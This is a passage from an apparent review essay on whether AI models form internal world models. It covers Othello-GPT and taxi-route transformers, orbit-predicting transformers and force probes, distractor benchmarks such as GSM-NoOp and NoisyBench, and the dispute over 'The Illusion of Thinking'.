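To test whether Othello-GPT used this internal board to choose its moves, they edited the activity so that one square appeared to hold a disc of the other colour, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. Errors also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, on boards that no legal game can reach. Freeborn treats Othello-GPT as a case of understanding through an internal model, and the edits are good evidence that it meets the requirement of derivation.

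Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board. A weighted sum of the model's internal activity reveals each square's contents with up to 99.6% accuracy if the options are "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never more than 75% if they are "black", "white" and "empty". The model represents the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A negative result can therefore mean that researchers looked for a representation in the wrong terms, rather than that it is absent.

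Nanda and colleagues also found that the internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes identified the legal moves before it had computed the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once most squares are full. Editing the internal board still changed the model's moves late in the game, so the model seems to use more than one method.

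*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and reports further evidence that such models learn the board.

### How both findings can hold

The training data partly explains this. When Vafa and colleagues ran their 2024 tests on Othello-GPT, the version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and the version trained on championship games scored 0.00. When they replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the random-game version still produced a valid game 97% of the time, and the championship version only 5% of the time. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so predicting their games requires little knowledge of what would happen after the others. Shortest routes likewise leave out most of the turns a driver could take.

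This cannot explain why the 2025 probe found merging in models trained on a similarly large set of Othello games. The probe and the 2024 tests measure different things. The 2024 tests use continuations of the game itself, and a model can pass them by working out the relevant squares when they become important. The probe measures how the model generalises to a new task, where it may give more weight to some distinctions than to others.

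Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why a transformer would encode some squares more strongly. A square that has no effect on the next move gets no direct support from the loss on that move. But the network can still learn to encode it for two reasons:

- Later steps can look back at what the network computed earlier, so information that is useless now may reduce the loss on a later move.
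- The network uses the same weights at every step, so a calculation that it learns for moments when the square matters also runs when it doesn't.

They measured these influences while training a transformer on random Othello games. The total influence towards encoding a square was roughly twice as strong when the square affected the next move. For the other squares, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero but the two indirect ones were positive, so researchers could still read these squares from the model's activity, though less accurately. Next-step training therefore weakens these distinctions but does not necessarily erase them.

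The taxi model trained on random walks also contained a much better map than its routes suggested. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal activity and found a distinct code for almost every intersection. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activity at least 90% of the time. They could also identify from the activity which intersection a legal move would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy. When they replaced the code for the taxi's position with that of a different intersection, the model usually chose the right move for the new one.

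They traced the illegal moves to the way the model keeps track of its position. It packs thousands of intersection codes into a small space, so the codes overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's code can outweigh it, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happened mostly on long rides, while the destination was still far away. The routes used to reconstruct the map had a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, whereas training rides typically began nine moves from their destination. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after each move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

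This also changes what the compression score means. In all 146 pairs of rides that Beckmann and colleagues examined from that test, the model had encoded the same, correct intersection after both rides, yet 94 of the pairs failed. They failed because the continuations were difficult, not because the model had encoded different endpoints. Random errors were perhaps also a poor comparison for the reconstructed map, since a model that no longer encodes its position correctly can make several wrong moves in a row.

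The codes do show some next-step coarsening. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes, so the model can often confuse them without getting the next move wrong. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller model first learned groups of intersections that allow the same moves and only later learned to separate the members of each group. Similar codes could also explain the results of the inductive bias probe. With only 100 examples, a model may give two cases the same label because their codes are close, even if it can tell them apart when the task requires it.

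The original conclusion largely holds, however, for the model trained on shortest paths. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of its intersections, and they recovered the correct next intersection only 23.5% of the time. The model did have a fairly accurate internal signal for the direction of the destination. It found the true shortest route in 97% of the original tests, so its excellent score on the training task was poor evidence that it had learned the map.

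Even Othello-GPT makes errors that the usual test misses, because that test checks only the model's top choice. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) instead measures the probability the model gives to illegal moves, which is low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. Random test games may also miss rare failures, so *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) searches for legal sequences of chess moves that make a model predict an illegal one. A single such sequence proves that the model has not fully learned the rules, whatever its average score.

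Developers can also change the training task so that it rewards more distinctions. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained taxi models on shortest paths to predict several future turns at once, which improved their compression scores. Teoh and colleagues add a second task, in which the transformer's next internal state must be predictable from its current one and the next token. On the line, the three groups would fail at this, because the current group and the next token don't determine the next group.

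Beckmann and colleagues tested that method on random walks through Manhattan. The streets they could read from a small model became more accurate, rising from 81.9% to 94.8%, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. The choice of training rides mattered much more. Every model they trained on random walks had a far better internal map than the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes.

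## How different internal models predict the same planetary orbits

The taxi models differed inside largely because their training rides differed, but models can also differ inside when they share the same data, design and test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out examples. Similarly, knowing that x + y = 10 isn't enough to tell whether the numbers are 5 and 5 or 1 and 9. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

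Underspecification is different from a shortcut that the training data favour. If grass is the best clue to a cow in the training photographs, every well-trained network should rely on it and fail in the same way elsewhere. With underspecification, the data don't favour one clue over another, so an arbitrary detail can determine which one a network uses. One such detail is the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues varied only details of this kind in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. The ordinary test scores barely changed, but the results of stress tests, which examine specific behaviour under changed conditions, differed between copies of the same system.

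It is hard to say what such copies contain, because nobody has a complete theory of what a chest X-ray network should contain. Planetary orbits are a better test case. Physics has two famous accounts of them, and both predict a planet's position extremely well.

### Two ways to continue an orbit

Early in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that a planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Isaac Newton later derived this motion from a force. A star of mass m₂ pulls a planet of mass m₁ at distance r with a force of

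F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant of nature.

A program built on Kepler's account would fit an ellipse to all the past positions and move the planet along it. A program built on Newton's needs only the last two. The step between them gives the planet's velocity, and the star's pull then bends its path. If Δt is the time between observations, M is the star's mass and positions are measured from the star, the rule is roughly

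next = 2 × current − previous − Δt² × GM × current / r³.

Suppose GM = 1, Δt = 0.2, and the planet moves on a circle of radius 1. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step ago. The ellipse program moves it along the circle to (0.9801, 0.1987), and the force program moves it to (0.9799, 0.1987). No ordinary test of predicted positions would distinguish the two programs, even though only the force program calculates a force.

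### An accurate predictor and its nonsensical forces

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would progress from Kepler's laws to Newton's, as physicists did. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the coordinates of each star and its planets over time. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

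A planet moves so little between observations that a high R² is easy to achieve. Judging by the study's error figures, a rule that the planet stays put would have an R² of about 0.998, measured against always guessing the average position on its orbit. The transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the rule's for the next step, and roughly 1,000 times smaller for a prediction 100 steps ahead.

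The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. For the eight planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits, to five samples of its predictions for other systems. One formula was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). None of the five resembled Newton's law.

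As a check, the researchers ran the same search on a simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities and based its predictions on the two most similar labelled cases. The search found Newton's law in this model's predictions on all five samples, so it can find the law when a model's predictions follow it.

The five formulas support the conclusion that no simple law describes the fine-tuned model's predictions, not that the transformer held five different laws. All five came from one fine-tuned model and one test set, from which the researchers drew 1,000 points at a time. If predictions follow no simple law, a formula search may well return a different formula on each run.

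The comparison was also uneven, because only the simple model received the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the transformer could hardly work it out from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions reveal their masses. The formula still wrongly made the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

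A smaller experiment used language models, which had been trained on plenty of text about gravity. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. They called the force only an "outcome" in the prompt and asked for the missing values. In the published example, multiplying either of the two visible outcomes by the squared distance from the star gives 0.0212. A solver who suspected gravity could have found the missing values by dividing 0.0212 by each new squared distance. Most of the models' answers were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models have long since surpassed these three, but a lack of exposure to the law can't explain the failure.

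### Coordinates, noise and the length of memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the design of the orbit transformer and tried to fix it. They first suspected the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, which ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is random at the start of training. The embeddings of neighbouring bins are therefore initially no more alike than those of distant bins, and the model has to learn the order of all 7,000.

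The model learned this order only roughly. Liu and colleagues searched the original trained model for the weighted sum of the embedding's components that best matched the true coordinate, and the best match had an R² of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that leaves a typical error of nearly 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. In simpler experiments with sine waves, finer bins made the problem worse. By the formula the researchers fitted, each doubling of the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

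They call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a model that can't locate a planet can't compute its distance from the star. That seems too strong, since the same model predicted positions very precisely. It must have recovered them somewhere beyond its embeddings, perhaps in a form that can't be extracted with a weighted sum.

The obvious alternative to tokens is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. When a model predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to handle imperfect input. With a suitable amount of noise, the models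 using continuous coordinates outperformed the best token-based model at every size of training set.

Even so, whether the repaired model learned forces depended on its context length, the number of past positions it received as input. The table gives approximate R² values for how well a linear probe (a weighted sum of the network's internal activity) recovered two kinds of quantity.

| Positions the model could see | Shape and orientation of the ellipse | Force |
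|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

When the network was given 100 positions, it represented the ellipse's length and width almost perfectly, along with a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the star. When it was given two, it represented the gravitational force. Between 100 and two positions, the change from one representation to the other was gradual.

The network that fitted ellipses predicted better. Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave lower errors, and they attribute this to noise. If every coordinate is off by about 0.1, a velocity calculated from two positions 0.2 time units apart is off by about 0.7 in each direction, which is too inaccurate to be useful for a planet moving at a speed of 1. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages most of this noise away. So a developer who chose a network by its test score would get the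 one with the less accurate force. Among these networks, a better score is evidence against a precise internal force, much as a high score in the cow example was evidence against recognising the animal's outline.

The experiment also helped the two-position network more than it may seem. The researchers tried a context of two because they knew that Newton's law needs exactly that many positions. Two are enough only because every star in their data had the same mass, with GM = 1. In the circular example, the planet's next x-coordinate is about 0.98 if GM = 1 and 0.94 if GM = 2, and the network cannot determine from the last two positions which value of GM applies. The stars in the original study ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so a network restricted to two positions could not have predicted those orbits well. It would have needed a third position to determine how sharply the path bends.

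### Frozen and fine-tuned models

In a reply from the same month, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit transformer had learned a good deal about force, but that fine-tuning it for the test wrecked what it had learned. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so later measurements describe the altered model. The researchers repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze its weights and trained only a linear probe on its internal activity. They then compared this method with others on 50 test sets outside the training range.

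| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 82% |

In a separate test on the real solar system, the fine-tuned model's correlation for Jupiter was about −0.9, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

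Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues trained several networks to predict how simulated supernova explosions develop, and all of them did it badly. Consistent with this, a linear probe on the best frozen network failed to recover the internal energy of the gas, with an average error of 140%. After full fine-tuning the error was 18%. That figure alone would suggest that the original network had learned the physics, but the fine-tuning labels had taught it the answer. This is the most damaging result for tests that rely on fine-tuning, because it means that neither a pass nor a fail is reliable on its own.

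Their account of the damage to the orbit model is less well supported. They describe fine-tuning as erasing the planet's speed and its distance from the star from the later layers. Their evidence is that, among the neurons that had changed most, the correlation between each quantity and the single neuron that tracked it best fell by about 0.15. That drop is too small to count as erasure, and the information may have survived as a pattern across many neurons.

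They also point to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of exactly 1. A model can fit such data without tracking the star's mass, so it may use rules that work only for that mass. This is a fair objection to the test on our own solar system, whose planets all share one Sun. It does not apply to the nonsensical formulas, which came from fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with varied stars. The objection also weakens the new comparison, because the frozen model's probe was trained on 10,000 orbits drawn from the full training range. Some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 may therefore come from better data instead of frozen weights.

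The frozen model also did not yield Newton's law cleanly. The best formula from symbolic regression was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. Internò and colleagues count the first term as the recovered law, but it includes neither mass. Two simpler candidates had no inverse-square term. On the real planets, the probe's correlation for Venus was only about 0.4.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that fine-tuning tests have some value. The researchers trained orbit transformers of nearly the same size in several ways, then fine-tuned them all identically, with 25 force values per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain transformer averaged 0.337, and another version averaged 0.544. The second version tracked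 each planet's position relative to its star and was also trained to predict how its internal representation of the planet would change as the planet moved.

Since the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must come from what the models had learned before it. Neither score is good, since they correspond to arrows that are off by about 70 and 57 degrees. The force results also come from only one training run of each model.

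Ranking the versions by prediction gave a different order again. The version that predicted positions most accurately had a built-in component for the distances and relative motions between bodies. Its average squared error was less than half that of the version with the best force directions. Adding the component reduced the error from 0.203 to 0.063, but the planets' angular momentum drifted further from its correct constant value (0.61, against 0.45 without the component). Constant angular momentum is equivalent to Kepler's equal-area law, so the more accurate predictions also violated that law more.

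### Whether the network uses the force

A probe can find a force in a model that never computes one. Rearranging the earlier rule gives the planet's acceleration, which is the force per unit of its mass:

acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / Δt².

A planet's acceleration can be estimated as a weighted sum of three successive positions. The ellipse program moves the planet around a circle without calculating any force, yet its prediction gives an acceleration of (0.98007 − 2 + 0.98007)/0.04, or −0.997, along the x-axis, where the true value is −1. If a linear probe can read a network's last two positions and its next prediction from the network's internal state, the probe can also recover the force.

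Internò and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probe's error that shrinks as the model's prediction error shrinks, and they treat this as a reason to trust the probe. It is equally a reason for caution, because a force that the probe can read from the model may be a by-product of good prediction. Their control, a probe on raw positions, scored only 0.45, but it doesn't exclude this possibility because raw positions don't include the model's prediction of the next position.

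The two-position network's accuracy is harder to explain with the weighted sum. That sum is a poor approximation when a planet moves far around its star in a single step, and some of the orbits in that study pass very close to the star. The network's R² of 0.999 across all the orbits suggests that it computed the force itself.

Computing the force would not prove that the network used it to predict. In the Othello work, Li and colleagues showed that the network used its internal board by editing the board and watching the predicted moves change. A researcher could run the same test here by doubling the internal force in the circular example. If the network uses that force, the predicted x-coordinate should fall from about 0.98 to 0.94. Neither of the February papers reports such an edit, so it remains open whether the network meets Freeborn's requirement, for forces, that a system derive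 its answers from its model.

### Whether an ellipse is enough

Liu and colleagues' better predictor, the 100-position network, fits ellipses to orbits. They describe this as fitting curves to past data, "effectively memorizing the training distribution", and credit understanding only to a network that represents the gravitational force. But by Freeborn's criteria the 100-position network is not memorising, because it predicted orbits outside its training data using a few numbers that describe each orbit's real shape.

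Freeborn discusses a closely related case, an imaginary machine that learns the motion of Mars from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations, which Kepler used. One version fits smooth curves to Mars's position in the sky over time. It captures some real patterns, including the planet's periodic backward loops, but doesn't represent an orbit. The other version assumes that Mars follows an ellipse around the Sun and learns the ellipse's dimensions. When Freeborn ran it, it produced an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how stretched the ellipse is) of 0.096, close to the modern values of 687 and 0.093. Freeborn credits this version with more understanding, but has reservations because the programmer supplied the ellipse.

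Freeborn leaves open whether a network could manage without such help. The 100-position network is a fairly good sign that one can, because it learned from positions alone and nobody built an ellipse into it.

Freeborn defines understanding separately for each property of a target, so this network can understand the shape of an orbit without understanding the force behind it. The difference would matter as soon as something disturbed the orbit. If an asteroid struck the planet halfway through the 100 positions, the planet would follow a new ellipse from then on. The network that computes forces would need only two positions after the collision to predict the planet's motion. The other network's input would mix positions from two different ellipses, so its predictions should be wrong unless its training had included collisions.

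Both networks would probably fail to predict orbits around a heavier star. The two-position network was trained only on orbits where GM is 1, and it has no input for a different value. A student who knows Newton's law would only need to change the value of GM. Liu and colleagues expect a network with the right mechanism to handle situations outside its training data far better, but they present this as speculation, and their experiments do not test it.

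## Irrelevant material and added complexity in the question

Testers can also change a question without changing its correct answer, for example by adding irrelevant material, called a distractor. Irrelevant features in the training data affect what a system learns, but a distractor is added after training, so it can only affect how the system uses what it has learned.

To measure the effect, the tester asks each question with and without the distractor and compares the scores:

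fall = accuracy without the distractor − accuracy with it.

Both versions of the question pose the same problem, so a hard subject lowers both scores and doesn't by itself make the score fall from one version to the other. This comparison applies Freeborn's test for memorisation to wording, and it has the same weakness, because somebody has to decide that the added material is harmless.

### Five small kiwis

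Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known distractor test in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and turned them into templates with changeable names and numbers. They then added a statement irrelevant to the answer and named the result GSM-NoOp, short for "no operation".

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five and answered 185.

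The researchers also made questions harder by adding relevant clauses, such as a discount on a large phone bill. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
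| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. The strongest of them, o1-preview, handled two extra steps but lost 15 points when the questions included one statement that required no extra step. The added length alone therefore doesn't explain the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. They noticed, for example, that models tended to multiply whenever a question mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

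*BanglaMATH* (2025) added irrelevant details to school mathematics questions in Bangla and found similar falls. Adding two details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

### A graduate economics exam

Akimitsu (2026) ran a much larger test on more recent models in *Wrong and More Confident*. The exam has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems on subjects such as monopoly, labour supply and bargaining, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. Akimitsu wrote a second version of every problem that adds a "red herring", a passage that looks relevant but has no economic bearing on the answer. The typical problem is 226 words long, and the typical red herring adds 37.

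Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times with a request to explain the answer and five times without, giving 45,600 answers, of which Akimitsu could score 45,402. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded most of them against the verified answers, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

The models answered 58.7% of the clean problems correctly and about 46% of those with a red herring. Akimitsu estimates the drop at 12.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 18. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the red herring, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained a negligible 0.2 points.

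Some models write out their working at length before they answer, which might help them notice that a passage is irrelevant. Akimitsu sorted the models by whether they write out their working in this way.

| Type of model | Number | Clean | With red herring | Fall in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
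| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning offers no protection. The drops in points are too similar for a statistical test to tell the types of model apart, although Akimitsu describes this as a null result, not as proof that the types are alike. The results look less uniform in the last column, calculated from the same figures, where the models that reason by default lost a smaller share of the answers they had been getting right. The groups also contain different models, so the comparison doesn't show how switching reasoning on would affect any one model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for instance, took the exam with reasoning off because that was their default setting.

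Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant details to the pictures in 506 questions. They compared models with versions of the same models given extra training in reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, while its five reasoning versions lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version 4.0. In these small open models, reasoning training was associated with larger losses. GPT-5, a much stronger model, lost 3.6 points. The added detail was mentioned in 53% of its wrong answers but only 9% of its correct ones, which suggests that the detail had often entered its reasoning.

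The economics exam supports the same conclusion. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the red herring reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning hardly changed (85.9% against 84.6%). When the models were wrong, their answers usually still followed from their reasoning, so a reader who checked only for consistency would not have caught the mistake. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six percentage points but did not reduce the loss of accuracy caused by the red herring.

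Scores fell most on the problems that the models had rated easiest, dropping 17.6 points on the easiest quarter and 6.1 on the hardest. Part of the difference arises because a model that never solves a problem cannot do worse on it. Models never solved the problem in 42% of cases in the hardest quarter, compared with 14% in the easiest.

The exam has no version padded with neutral text of the same length, so it cannot separate the effect of a tempting passage from the effect of a longer question. Akimitsu also keeps the problems private to stop developers from training on them. This is sensible, but it prevents readers of the study from judging how irrelevant the red herrings are.

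The newest models in the exam include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7 Max. Qwen3.7 Max was the most accurate overall, at 79%, and among the least affected. But across all 38 models, accuracy on the clean problems did not predict how far accuracy fell. There appear to be no published results for later models, so the 12.3-point figure applies to models from before the second half of 2026.

### Unrelated text and misleading text

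Irrelevant material can take very different forms. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) separate several of them in *Lost in the Noise*, which introduces the NoisyBench benchmark. They added a random document, a random conversation or a "hard negative" to questions from existing tests. To make the hard negatives, they had a language model write material that resembled each question without helping to answer it.

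The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the reasoning tests and on the retrieval tests, in which a model has to find the answer in documents.

| Test | Clean | Random document | Random conversation | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA (retrieval) | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG (retrieval) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Musique (retrieval) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
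| BBEH-Mini (mixed reasoning) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |

Random text barely affected this model's retrieval scores, while hard negatives more than halved two of them. A hard negative is not only irrelevant but also written to look like evidence, so the model can mistake it for the real evidence when deciding which documents to rely on. A person given the same documents might also pick the wrong one. The large falls are therefore evidence that the model is easy to mislead, but only indirect evidence about its grasp of the subject.

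The 12-point fall on graduate science questions is harder to excuse, because there is no apparent reason to use a random document. Random text sometimes hurt other models more than a hard negative did. When Lee and colleagues added a random document, DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 70.0 to 41.0 on MultihopRAG, but with a hard negative it dropped only to 63.3. The effect of added text evidently depends on the model and the task as well as on how relevant the text looks.

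Other models have ignored far larger amounts of irrelevant text. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen open models with at most 27 billion parameters. They gave each model four rules that form a chain (if A then B, if B then C, and so on), stated that A holds, and asked whether the last item is true. They then mixed in up to 128 rules about unrelated items. All the items had meaningless random names, so the models could not rely on facts about the world learned in training.

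With 128 irrelevant rules, several models still answered every question correctly, including gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3.5-9B. Nine of the sixteen models never fell below 95%. Others did worse with fewer irrelevant rules. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% with 32, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64. Each score is based on only 20 questions, so one mistake lowers it by five percentage points.

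How closely irrelevant material is tied to the question seems to matter more than how much of it there is. The 128 irrelevant rules that a small model can ignore share no names with the chain, so a model that starts from A and follows the names never has to consider them. The remark about five small kiwis, which o1-mini could not ignore, concerns the fruit that the question asks about.

A model that answered "True" to every question in this part of the study would have scored 100%, because "True" was always the correct answer. In another part, Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted a middle step of the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. The seven models that answer without reasoning first scored almost zero, usually because they answered "True". Their perfect scores on the other questions are therefore weak evidence that they followed the chain.

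The result for gpt-oss:20b is more convincing because the model answered "Indeterminate" to 72.5% of the contradictory questions, so it was not simply repeating one word. But even the zeros are open to dispute, because the prompt gave no instructions for conflicting premises, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including the one in the question.

### Errors over many steps

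A question can also become harder because it needs more steps. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability

pⁿ.

At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9%, it is about 90%. So a small difference in reliability that would be hard to detect in a short test can determine whether a system usually fails or usually succeeds at a long task.

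Failure on a long problem is weak evidence against understanding. A clerk who gets one addition in a hundred wrong understands addition, but will get the wrong total for most columns of a hundred numbers. Success on a long problem can be much stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with understanding gets 99% of steps right and a system without it gets 90%. On a ten-step problem, the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 35%, so success has a likelihood ratio of 2.6 in favor of understanding. With 100 steps, the ratio is about 14,000, because the second system almost never succeeds. Failure at 100 steps lowers the probability of understanding only from 0.50 to 0.39.

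This calculation assumes that a system without understanding has to get lucky at every step. If one shortcut gives the answer to the whole problem, extra steps add no evidence. In the logic-chain study, the correct answer was again always "True" on chains of 128 steps with no irrelevant rules. Fourteen of the sixteen models scored at least 95% on these chains, and the models that always answered "True" on the contradictory questions all scored 100%. The scores imply a reliability of at least 99.96% per step, which is impressive for small systems, but only if the models worked through every rule.

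The formula also holds only if a system never corrects its mistakes. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, makes this objection to arguments that language models must fail at long tasks. If a system makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

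Lawsen was replying to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study that received wide press coverage. It gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models of the time, such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

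Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities and could not reliably follow an explicit algorithm.

A constant rate of small slips would produce much the same collapse. At 99% reliability per move, a system would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. Instructions would not help such a system, because it would fail at carrying out the procedure, not at finding it. But a constant error rate would not predict the shrinking effort, or that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move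 100 with ten.

Lawsen first attributed the failures to the length of the answer. Listing the moves takes about ten tokens each, and some answers included a remark that the model was stopping to avoid excessive length. By Lawsen's own figures, however, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and most of the models failed before nine. Lawsen therefore argues that the models chose to stop before the limit forced them to.

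Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of listing the moves. They did so very accurately, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that they could produce the procedure, but it doesn't establish that they could carry it out. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model might have memorised it.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. Even with these short answers, the model began to fail at around eight disks. They infer that output limits were only part of the problem. But splitting the task does not reduce the number of moves that have to be right, so accumulated errors could still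 explain the failures.

Two copies of the model were also made to take turns, and they failed in a different way. The pair struggled from four disks onwards, usually making no illegal moves but going back and forth between the same positions. Slips in execution would not cause this, so these runs look more like a failure to plan.

The other disputed puzzle was River Crossing. Several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more. Lawsen pointed out that no solution exists for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong on puzzles that could not be solved.

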